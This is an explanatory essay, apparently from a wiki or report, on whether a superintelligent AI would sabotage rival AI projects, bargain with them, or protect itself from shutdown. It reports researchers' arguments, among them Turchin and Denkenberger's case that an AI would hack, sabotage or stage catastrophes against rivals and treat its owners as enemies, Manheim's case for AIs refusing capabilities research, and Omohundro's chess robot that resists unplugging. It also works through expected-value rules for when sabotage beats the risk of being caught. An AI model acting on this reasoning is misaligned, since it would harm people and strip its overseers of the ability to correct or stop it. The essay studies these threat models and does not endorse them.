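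Stopping an unfinished rival is plausibly easier than fighting a finished superintelligence, because an unfinished AI can't defend itself. A project needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and it stalls if it loses any of them. A finished superintelligence could copy itself, hide the copies and plan as well as its opponent. But an unfinished project has owners, and often a government, who may defend it. Stopping one team also leaves others free to try. If a new project started every year and the AI had a 99% chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all of them for 50 years would be about 61% (0.99 to the power of 50).

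This gives a superintelligence a reason to look for a permanent solution. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence either to end humanity's ability to build competitors or to become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that it may be unable to become that strong, because some attacks may always take substantial resources to defend against.

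An AI could also let a project finish but influence the new system's goals. Arbital lists this as a separate strategy, in which the AI gives future intelligences goals whose best attainable outcome is almost the same as the best outcome for its own goals. An AI that helps its developer with research might have a chance to do this, and would then have a reason to speed the project up.

In this argument, timing distinguishes rivals from the other problems an AI might face. An AI that lacks robots can usually try again a year later, but a rival that exists by then may be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about premature action for this reason. Arbital likewise treats the growing risk of a competing superintelligence as one of the few reasons for an AI to stop waiting for near-certain success.

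### The first-mover effect

An AI gains most from preventing rivals if the first superintelligence can settle the future for everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on what kind of mind first crosses some key threshold.

The effect requires two assumptions. The first is that an unfriendly AI can wipe out humanity if it is the first to pass the threshold. The second is that a friendly AI, if it is first, can stop a hostile AI from arising or from harming people, or find some other way to keep intelligent life safe. Both assumptions are about the AI's abilities rather than its goals.

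Yudkowsky suggests several possible thresholds, including the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement sets off a chain of about 1,667 on average, and the chain dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the average number grows without limit. An AI just past this point might become superintelligent within weeks, while one just short of it stalls. The first AI to cross the threshold then wins if no other project crosses it in those few weeks.

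Another possible threshold is rapid infrastructure. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before a competitor, and invent nanotechnology six hours before the competitor does. It could then use its fast manipulators to shut down the competitor's research within those six hours. Yudkowsky concludes that the first AI to cross the threshold wins, however small its lead. Alternatively, one AI might absorb a unique resource, such as the internet, and keep everyone else out of it.

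In the six-hour example, nanotechnology must work almost as soon as the AI invents it, and the AI must also find and reach the competitor in time. Hanson's doubts about a sudden, self-contained industry apply fully here. A six-hour lead would help very little if new machines take months to build and test.

Yudkowsky uses humans as his historical evidence. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but humans crossed the thresholds of language, technology and abstract thought first and ended up with all the technology. This shows that a modest difference in ability can have enormous consequences, but not that a narrow lead is enough, because chimpanzees were not about to invent writing when humans did. Yudkowsky says he can't calculate how likely the effect is, but in 2008 he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome.

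He wrote the chapter for people who want a good outcome, and he concluded that the first AI must be friendly. By the same reasoning, a friendly AI has a motive to stop other projects, since any of them might produce an AI that isn't friendly.

### Weapons as an instrumental subgoal

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI whose goals are unbounded, or at least cover the whole Earth, will come into conflict with others and will need the means to win. They define militarisation as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, along with a strategy for using them. This definition is broad enough to include a program that wipes a competitor's files, which makes the claim easier to defend but also means that a militarised AI might have no conventional weapons.

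Turchin and Denkenberger count an AI's owners among its enemies, since they could switch it off. They also list nation states, other teams working on AI, existing AIs, and hypothetical enemies such as a future system or an alien AI in space. Nation states are the most powerful today, but Turchin and Denkenberger think that stopping rival teams would probably be more urgent than disarming states, because an AI may be a much harder opponent than a government. A rival team could also create an equal overnight, whereas a state's strength usually changes over years.

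An AI that targeted rival AI teams first might end up fighting states anyway. Every team works in some country, and a government that regards its AI companies as a national asset may treat an attack on one as an attack on itself.

Turchin and Denkenberger also claim that a benevolent AI would face the same pressure. It would have to be able to reach everyone on Earth to protect them from other AIs, so it might gain power in much the same way as a paperclip-maker. It would prefer not to hurt anyone, but if its success were in doubt, it could sacrifice some lives for an extremely good future if an expected-utility calculation favored doing so. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a failure of this style of ethics, and compare it with communist governments' acceptance of millions of victims for an ideal society that never arrived.

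Suppose a benevolent AI expects a rival to kill eight billion people and thinks an attack that kills 10,000 people would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. The attack would save 80 million lives on average. An AI that only adds up lives would therefore attack, but one that refuses to kill, or that leaves such decisions to its legitimate operators, would not. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that any AI must behave like a military maximiser while the struggle lasts or lose to one that does, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime.

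That answer assumes a struggle in which nobody protects those who don't fight. A benevolent AI with powerful human allies could leave that protection to them. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves argue that an AI that cooperates with its owners has an advantage, since it doesn't have to hide from or fight them while it improves. They expect military organisations to gain the most from owning such an AI, which they might use against other people.

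### Means of stopping a project

The mildest way to block a rival project is persuasion. An AI might convince a company, perhaps correctly, that its project is unsafe or unprofitable. The AI could also support regulation, such as licences for the largest computers or a treaty that limits training. Its own developer might be eager to help hold back competitors, and neither would have to hide that aim. People who want to reduce the risks of AI ask for the same rules, so an AI's support for such rules reveals little about its goals.

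The argument is alarming because an AI might use sabotage or force to stop rival projects. Turchin and Denkenberger mention destroying data, introducing errors and intimidating researchers, and they expect an AI with this aim to develop its hacking skills before its other abilities. Force could range from an attack on a single site to a war.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI's method of stopping rival projects to depend on how advanced it is. A "young AI" is only slightly above human level and under severe time pressure. It can't spend long looking for the most elegant plan, so it will probably prefer a simple and brutal one. A more advanced AI with its own nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone. They suggest that staging a global catastrophe may be the most effective way for a young AI to stop many teams at once. In the military chapter they add the condition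 that the AI has an independent energy supply and a safe location. A young AI is unlikely to have these, because it depends on power stations run by the people it would harm.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is also doubtful about dramatic action by an early system. It argues that, if progress is fairly slow, the first artificial general intelligence won't be able to destroy rivals' chips with tiny robots. That system would have to begin with more conventional methods, such as hacking computers to sabotage projects, and it probably wouldn't try to stop them all.

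### How soon a second superintelligence might follow

How much time an AI has to stop its rivals depends on how close behind they are. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams, each finishing at a random moment within the same year. The 1,000 finishing times divide the year into 1,001 stretches, counting those before the first team and after the last. No stretch is more likely to be long than any other, so they all have the same average length. For n teams and a period of length T, the average gap between the first and second finishers is therefore

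T/(n + 1).

A year has 8,760 hours, which gives an average gap of about 8.8 hours. Turchin and Denkenberger give the median as "around eight hours", but the median is shorter because occasional long gaps raise the average. The chance that the gap is longer than x is (1 − x/T)^n, which equals one half when x is about six hours.

They don't believe 1,000 teams are really in this race, because most of those teams work on narrow AI. In a companion paper, they estimate that 100 teams are within two years of one another. The table adds a case with only five serious competitors. Its last column uses a week because that is how long Yudkowsky's imagined route to nanotechnology takes.

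| Teams | Period in which they finish | Average gap | Median gap | Chance that the second team finishes within a week of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 6.1 hours | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 2 years | 7.2 days | 5.0 days | 62% |
| 5 | 1 year | 2 months | 1.6 months | 9% |

With 1,000 teams, the AI would have hours to stop the second team, and another would finish about every nine hours after that. With five, it would have two months on average and only four teams to stop. More teams would therefore leave the AI less time and make stopping them all look more hopeless.

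All these figures assume that each team's finishing date is independent of the others. Real teams read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, so a discovery that lets one finish may soon let several finish. Spying has the same effect. Turchin and Denkenberger mention Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed American nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. They also say that a team that hears a competitor has started may rush to launch an AI that isn't ready. As an example of a close race, they cite the telephone, for which Bell and Gray filed patent papers within two hours of each other.

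Other factors would lengthen the gap. A company may be a year ahead of the others if it has far more computing power or its AI is already speeding up its research. Picking finishing dates at random doesn't account for such leads. The leading AI might also slow the other teams down, as the argument predicts.

We can't infer from the gap between two projects' finishing dates how far apart their systems will be in ability a month later. Bostrom expects the leader to pull further ahead as improvement becomes easier. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Turchin and Denkenberger cite, has argued that progress may slow as systems improve, which would let the second AI catch up. A six-hour lead could be decisive if improvement becomes easier but irrelevant if progress slows.

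### Goals that a rival would hardly threaten

An AI also has to compare the harm a rival might do with the risk of trying to stop it. Suppose the AI would fully achieve its goal in a world without rivals, and give that outcome a value of 1. If it does nothing, a rival appears in time to matter with probability r, and the AI then achieves only a fraction v of its goal. If it tries to stop the rival, it has a probability d of being caught and shut down, which leaves it with nothing. Otherwise the attempt works. Doing nothing is worth 1 − r(1 − v) and trying is worth 1 − d, so the AI should try only if

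d < r(1 − v).

Suppose an AI has an open-ended goal and a rival would claim half of everything, so that v is 0.5. If the rival is 80% likely to appear, the AI should try to prevent it as long as the risk of being caught is below 40%. An AI with a satiable goal, such as keeping one museum in good repair permanently, has less reason to try. It doesn't need other galaxies, and a rival might leave the museum alone. If v is 0.95 and the rival is still 80% likely to appear, the AI should try only if the risk is below 4%.

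Satiable goals are not always this safe. A rival that wanted every atom would take the museum too, so an AI with a satiable goal would have almost as much reason to stop that rival as an AI with an open-ended goal. A promise to spare the museum would satisfy the AI with the satiable goal, however.

A short horizon lowers r, because a rival that appears after the task has ended can do no harm. Suppose an AI cares only about this month's deliveries and estimates a 2% chance that a rival will appear in that time. Even if the rival would take half of what the AI values, the AI should accept at most a 1% risk to stop one. Any serious attempt at sabotage is probably riskier than that, so the AI should continue with the deliveries instead.

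Compatible goals raise v. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that two benevolent AIs with the same goals could agree that one will switch off, and that two whose goals agree on the main points could merge. Each would have to be sure the other wasn't lying. Researchers have proposed that AIs could show each other their source code, but Turchin and Denkenberger object that the code might be fake. If the AIs can't establish trust, both may arm themselves even though neither wants a fight.

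AIs' goals can also conflict even when they seem compatible to us. In the companion paper, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about humans and another that cares about all living things. People would probably be fine under either, but the second AI might see the first as purely evil. Two AIs that want the same thing for different populations may have as much reason to fight as two whose goals have nothing in common.

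### The successor problem

An AI that fears being overtaken could try to stay ahead by improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that this could create the rival it fears. He says people have reason to fear AIs more capable than themselves because nobody knows how to reliably give such systems the right goals, and an AI that builds something more capable than itself has the same problem.

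In Salib's example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful system and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel-collector begins to dismantle the computers that the paperclip-maker runs on. When the paperclip-maker tries to switch it off, the steel-collector destroys its creator.

Giving the new system a copy of the old goal may not prevent the two from competing. Suppose the original AI's goal is to maximize only the paperclips it makes itself. When that goal is copied into the new system, it covers only the paperclips the new system makes. The two systems then compete for the same wire despite having identical instructions, and the new system is better at getting it. The original could avoid this by giving both systems one shared score to maximize, or by rewriting its own code instead of building a second system.

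Salib replies that it is also dangerous for an AI to rewrite itself. Its goals might change in the process, and the changed version would not want to change them back. The AI might stop just before this happened, but Salib doubts that it could predict the moment unless it already understood its own workings very well.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and giving a successor the right goals. An AI that can improve itself but hasn't recognised the danger will do so. One that recognises the danger but can't yet control a successor's goals will want to wait until it can. Salib thinks that roughly human-level intelligence is more than enough to see the danger, while even humans find it hard to control an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress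 will level off for a time around human level, at least if the decision is up to the AIs.

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. As Salib notes, that model assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that the AI can't solve the problem of controlling their goals. Salib's argument doesn't depend on either assumption, but it does require the control problem to remain unsolved for some time after AIs become able to improve themselves.

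Some improvements carry little of this risk. An AI that runs on faster or additional chips may keep the same goals. According to Arbital, a mature AI should be able to copy itself almost perfectly using very few resources, for example by encrypting its copies' instructions so that random errors can't build up. But this applies to copies, and Salib is concerned about successors that think better than their makers.

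An AI may also be in a better position than its human developers were. A reply in the discussion of a related essay by David Manheim points out that an AI researcher would have its own program to study, as well as the training method that produced it. It could make many small changes and keep only those it approved of, which would favour gradual self-improvement over building a new system from scratch. An AI only slightly smarter than people might also solve the control problem outright. Salib's case is therefore much stronger against sudden leaps in ability than against careful steps.

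Competition gives an AI a reason to improve itself less cautiously. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that improves a copy of its code, runs the copy to test it and has to switch it off if it fails. The copy may be intelligent enough to resist, and could then become a rival itself. They expect an AI in an arms race to use copies anyway, because making smaller changes to itself would be safer but would give it less of an advantage.

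AI systems that companies train and replace face the successor problem even if they have no wish to improve themselves. Manheim argues in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that a model doing capabilities research is helping to build the system that will replace it, rather than improving itself. He thinks AIs should refuse any such work unless it is mainly about safety. He concedes that developers could punish a refusal or retrain the model until it complied.

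An AI that stopped improving itself would still face the risk that others would not stop. Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 chapter that AIs built never to exceed a fixed level of ability make no difference to the outcome if they aren't strong enough to stop unrestricted AIs. He compares this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up eventually, however many harmless cards come first. An AI that can't trust its own successor thus has a stronger reason to stop other projects but fewer means of doing so, because it has given up improvements that might have helped. Salib answers that AIs could agree to hold back together more easily than people can.

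Participants in tabletop exercises about the future of AI have acted out both halves of this argument. One participant recalls, in the discussion of Manheim's essay, a game in which the AIs were all misaligned and refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to be able to control the result. In another game, the American AI stopped contributing to more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge, but remained willing to sabotage Chinese progress because the United States was still racing against China. Humans played these AIs, so their choices are evidence only that the reasoning comes naturally to people who imagine being an AI in that position.

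## Could one AI shut out its rivals, or would it bargain with them?

An AI can have good reason to stop its rivals but lack a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. To have that advantage, it must be able to overcome governments and anyone else who resists, as well as being ahead of the second-best project.

A project that used such an advantage to stay dominant would become a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specifies that a singleton can prevent threats from inside and outside its domain, and effectively controls major features of that domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could fill this role, but so could a democratic world republic. A singleton may contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could also form without conquest, for instance if followers of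 a moral code that required them to favour one another grew in number until everyone else found it worthwhile to join. An AI could therefore have a decisive advantage and leave others alone, or become part of a singleton without ever having had such an advantage.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. One route is a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology that lets the leader stop others from catching up. For a single AI to take that route, each improvement would have to speed up the next, its ideas would have to stay mostly inside the project, and its rivals, including governments, would have to be too slow to copy or stop it.

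### Growth inside one project or across many

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on whether AI growth would be local to one project or spread across many. Hanson asks us to imagine investing in UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve its other tools. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He says bursts of mutual improvement happen, but at most three in human history have greatly changed the growth rate of the world economy for long, so he asks what would persuade an investor that UberTool had found another.

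The closest real case Hanson knows is that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who planned to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concludes that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the team's tools did too little to improve the team. An AI that rewrites its own program would have a much tighter loop.

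Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about whether AIs could share what they learn. In a summary printed with the debate, Kaj Sotala gives Yudkowsky's example of two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, and exchanging knowledge may be harder than learning everything again. Yudkowsky also suggests that a single large mind might invent more than a community, as one human brain invents more than a billion squirrel brains. Hanson replies that technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on common standards, as cars did once there were enough suppliers and repair shops. He expects that a community sharing small improvements would then advance faster than an AI working alone.

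Growth can feed on itself and still run into a limit, which Sotala illustrates with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction f of a project's work depends on one capability, and that capability becomes n times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose 90% of the work of building a better AI is thinking, and the project's AI does that thinking a thousand times faster. The project speeds up less than tenfold, because the other 10%, such as waiting for chips, takes as long as before. A project that made its own chips and electricity could speed up those parts too. This is why Yudkowsky expects races to become less stable as projects depend less on outside suppliers.

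Hanson lists 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead tends to widen if past wins help a competitor to win again, if the first to reach a resource can easily defend it, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards or if they buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepts the whole list and adds to it, so the dispute is about how much each factor would matter for AI. Hanson's historical evidence is mixed. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers, which he attributes mainly to information leaks. Neither could show in 2008 whether there was a dense cluster of powerful insights into AI design for one project to find. Hanson saw little sign of one in the AI research of the time.

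### What a three-month lead is worth

The same lead in time can be trivial or enormous depending on how fast capability grows. Suppose we can measure capability by how much research an AI does in a day, and two projects follow the same path with one of them L months behind. If capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead does about 19% more research than its rival (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19), which the rival could offset by buying more chips. If capability doubles every month, the leader does eight times as much (2^3 = 8).

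The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's stays constant as long as the doubling time does. If doublings get faster, the ratio grows even though the lead in months is the same. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a project with a three-month lead is 19% ahead at the end of the first year. Less than a year later, after its fifth doubling, it is nearly five times as capable as its rival. Sotala summarizes an extreme case in which simulated human minds run a thousand times faster than ours, so a country with a one-day lead gains more than two and a half years of research.

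An eightfold lead in research might still not be decisive. If the leader needs robots to act on its discoveries, and its stock of robots doubles only once a year, a three-month head start gives it 19% more robots than its rival. It would have to win with software, persuasion or some new kind of machine. An actor may also decline to use its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a short time after 1945, which Yudkowsky counts as a decisive military advantage, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

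### How close the developers are in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

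Three points is a small gap. Epoch AI found earlier in the year that eight points corresponded to about four months of progress, so three points would be about six weeks. The gap is also within the margin of error, since Epoch's range for one model released in June was 158 to 169.

Long leads have become rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but when Epoch AI checked in July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. A company can also lead in one field and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* points out that Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14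 months.

Leaks of the kind Hanson had in mind are easiest to see in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures how far these models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and counts the days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber skills.

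| Open-weight models compared | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, best model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American model on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
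| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures seem to fit Hanson's scenario better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies are within weeks of one another, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model that would have been among the best a few months ago. But the figures describe released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A company that followed UberTool's plan would keep its best system to itself, so its lead wouldn't appear in public rankings. A six-week gap would also matter far more if AI research sped up greatly.

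### Terms that rival AIs could agree on

If no AI can safely suppress the others, they may do better by making a deal. They could divide resources and each keep to its own share. They could rely on mutual deterrence, in which each remains able to destroy much of what the others value. Or they could build a joint successor whose goals combine theirs.

A deal can be better than a fight for both sides because fighting destroys resources. Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want resources worth 100 units. A fight would destroy 20 units, and A has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80. On average, A would get 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from fighting, and B would get 0.3 × 80 = 24. Any split of the original 100 that gives A more than 56 but less than 76 units is therefore better for both than a fight.

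Private information can prevent a bargain. If each AI believes that it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 units, but there are only 100 to share. They could try to correct the mistake by showing each other their strengths. But if A's advantage is that it knows of a secret flaw in B's software, A loses the advantage by revealing the flaw.

Commitment is even harder when one side is growing quickly. Suppose A and B agree on 60 units for A and 40 for B, and both expect A's chance of winning a fight to rise to 95% by next year. Fighting will then be worth 76 units to A, so A will want to break the agreement, and B can expect to keep no more than 24. B can get 24 on average by fighting now, so it gains nothing by waiting unless A can bind itself to the original terms. Self-reinforcing growth therefore makes peaceful deals less stable, because the balance of power behind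 them may not last.

Verification could help with both problems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that they are trustworthy. If their designs were too hard to read, the AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent their shared interests. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this may sound like a lot of trouble, but say that guaranteed agreements would be very valuable.

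No such method exists for today's large models, which even their developers only partly understand. Turchin and Denkenberger's worry that an AI might show fake code also remains, because the inspector has to know that the code it is examining is the code the other AI will run. The AIs' owners may also object, since a company has little reason to let a competitor's system look inside its own. AIs that wanted to trade source code might therefore first have to escape their owners' control.

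When two AIs merge their goals, the result can serve only one of them. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples, and each ton of steel makes the same number of either. They agree to build a successor that maximises 0.7 times the number of paperclips plus 0.3 times the number of staples. That successor will make only paperclips, because each ton of steel adds more to its score as paperclips than as staples. To get any staples, the second AI would have to insist on a fixed share of the steel, or on a random draw to decide which goal the successor serves. Merging works better when the goals use different resources, or when each AI would be nearly satisfied with a modest amount.

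A group of AIs that enforced such an agreement everywhere could count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which requires a single agency at the top but allows it to consist of several minds. To anyone outside the group, a successful bargain might look much like domination by a single AI.

### Who would be left out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a coalition of superintelligences to keep newcomers out. They think it would exclude humans too, so they doubt that competition among AIs would protect humanity. They argue that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people, since people would have little to offer and couldn't put up much of a fight.

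Hanson had given the opposite answer in 2008. He argued that even if AIs as a group became far more capable than people, they would still have to keep the peace among themselves. In his view, large societies do this through institutions such as property law, and it is hard to exterminate one class of owners while preserving the institutions that protect the others. Yudkowsky replied that much human cooperation comes from a sense of honour and group morality, which AIs might not have. Hanson thought this might be true of cooperation among people in daily contact, but not of large-scale cooperation, which depends on institutions even among humans.

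Yudkowsky and Soares's later reply seems stronger, because they grant that AIs might need the rule of law. But they deny that the law would have to include us. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. They also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and predict that its human residents would soon hold the real power. Similarly, European states fought one another for centuries but still divided most of Africa between them by treaty.

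Hanson's argument has more force at an early stage, when AIs would be using human courts, banks and power stations and could not easily replace them. It has less once they have built their own. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) offers a more hopeful comparison with cats, which get food, affection and often medical care from a species that is far better at cooperating than they are. But cats do well because many people like them. If that is the model, our safety depends on what the AIs value, and a balance of power among them adds little. (Whether people could offer AIs something worth trading for is a separate question.)

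### States that would sabotage each other

Governments face a similar choice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would have reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeded. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, enough to overturn even the nuclear balance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

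States would start by spying on developers' messages and devices. They could then escalate to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. A large data centre is hard to defend because it is fixed and visible. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

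Hendrycks and colleagues say this standoff is the default, but that keeping it stable would take work. States would have to make clear to one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should put large data centres far from cities. They would also need a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, perhaps by letting AI inspectors examine a site and report only whether it was creating new destabilising models. An AI inspector could in principle do this without passing on trade secrets, as a human inspector might. Rival AIs could use the same method to check an agreement without revealing their weaknesses.

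Critics doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for AI. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complains that it is unclear whether MAIM is meant as a prediction of what states will do or a recommendation. Treating it as a prediction, he argues that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because nobody knows exactly which step in AI development should trigger an attack, much of the work is hard to see, and a victim may be unable to identify the saboteur or retaliate. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, accepts that MAIM frames the strategic situation correctly but questions whether its threats are credible, in part because sabotage might not deny a rival much progress.

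AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is mainly about whether states could see enough of each other's progress. Faster AI development would make this harder. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves imagine automated research compressing a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a state that took a month to notice a project would have missed ten months of progress at today's rate.

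Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The critics can accept the first claim. A frightened, poorly informed state may well attack a rival's project, but its attacks may be badly timed and may not keep anybody safe.

The parallel with states is most useful for understanding why an AI might sabotage its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues assume only that states want to survive among others they can't trust. If that is enough to make a state consider sabotage, a superintelligence wouldn't need strange or hostile goals to consider it too. The parallel is much less useful for judging whether an AI could succeed. States have armies, territory and spies, and most would survive being caught sabotaging a rival. An AI running on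 its developer's computers has none of these, and its developer might shut it down or retrain it. AIs may also have options that states lack, such as reading each other's minds or merging into a successor that both trust.

### Would several balanced AIs be safer?

Many people would prefer a world with several superintelligences, none able to dominate. Bostrom gives the main reason in his discussion of singletons, world orders with one dominant decision-maker, where a single failure could affect everyone. If one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and improved surveillance might make it permanently stable. Several AIs could also watch one another. A misaligned AI planning a takeover would have to hide its plan from systems as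 capable as itself, some of which might profit from exposing it.

This protection depends on the AIs finding it hard to collude. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* similarly argues that the checks and balances in the US constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, might collude more easily than politicians do. A balance of power also has drawbacks even if it holds. Bostrom lists two that a good singleton could prevent: arms races, which are expensive even without a war, and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is racing for.

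A balance could also be temporary. If capability doubles monthly, the AIs must stay within days or weeks of one another to remain roughly equal, and one that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight early, as B did in the bargaining example. People who want to preserve a balance might try to keep ideas flowing between projects, since Hanson lists leaks among the things that stop a leader from pulling away. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states to secure the most advanced model weights, because terrorists could use them to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Publishing the weights would make it harder for one AI to dominate, but it would also give many more people the chance to release a dangerous one.

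## Self-protection: shutdown, damage and changed goals

An AI's operators can stop it from achieving its goal more easily than a rival can. They can switch it off, take away its computers or retrain it to want something else. These actions threaten, respectively, its running process, its hardware and other resources, and its goals. An agent with a reason to protect one of these may have no reason to protect the others.

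### Copies, successors and agents in the way

Suppose an AI runs as three identical copies in different data centres, each with an independent 10% chance of burning down this year. The chance of losing every copy is one in 1,000, so the AI has little reason to take risks to protect any single copy. Copying gives much less protection against retraining, because the operators can send the same update to all three.

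An AI might also step aside for a more capable successor with the same goal, but it can't be certain that the goals match. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects agents with many copies to go on preserving themselves because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Suppose a successor would achieve twice as much as the AI if their goals matched, and nothing of value if they didn't. The AI should then step aside only if the chance of a match is above 50%.

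Sometimes an agent's own operation hinders its goal. For example, an AI that aims to minimise a building's electricity use would do best to switch itself off if its own computers used more electricity than it saved.

Omohundro expects agents to resist most changes to their goals, but to accept one if the alternative is worse by their present standards. A defeated military system would accept a modification that kept some of its original goals rather than be destroyed, and a very poor system might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for payment.

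### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so one that maximises its expected wins has a reason to keep people away from the plug. This weakens roboticists' common reassurance that people can always unplug a robot. If a roboticist keeps trying, the robot has a reason to kill that person to prevent further attempts, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It has the same reason to toughen its body, keep backups in several places and defend itself against hackers. The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

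In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that even a robot fetching coffee has a reason to survive, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That reason ends when it delivers the cup, whereas a chess robot always has another game to win.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's argument, separates the claim that an AI could develop such drives from the claim that it very likely would. The review considers the first claim nearly certain, because each step in Omohundro's chess robot example makes the robot better at chess and so fits its original programming. The second claim requires that realistic AIs be willing to sacrifice anything else to their goals. People are a possible counterexample, since many make no effort to become more rational and some reject powerful careers. An AI that didn't already maximise a utility function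 might also hesitate to start, for fear of losing values it had left out of the function. The review still finds the chess robot useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, and designers can then explain how their own system differs from it.

### When resistance is worth the risk

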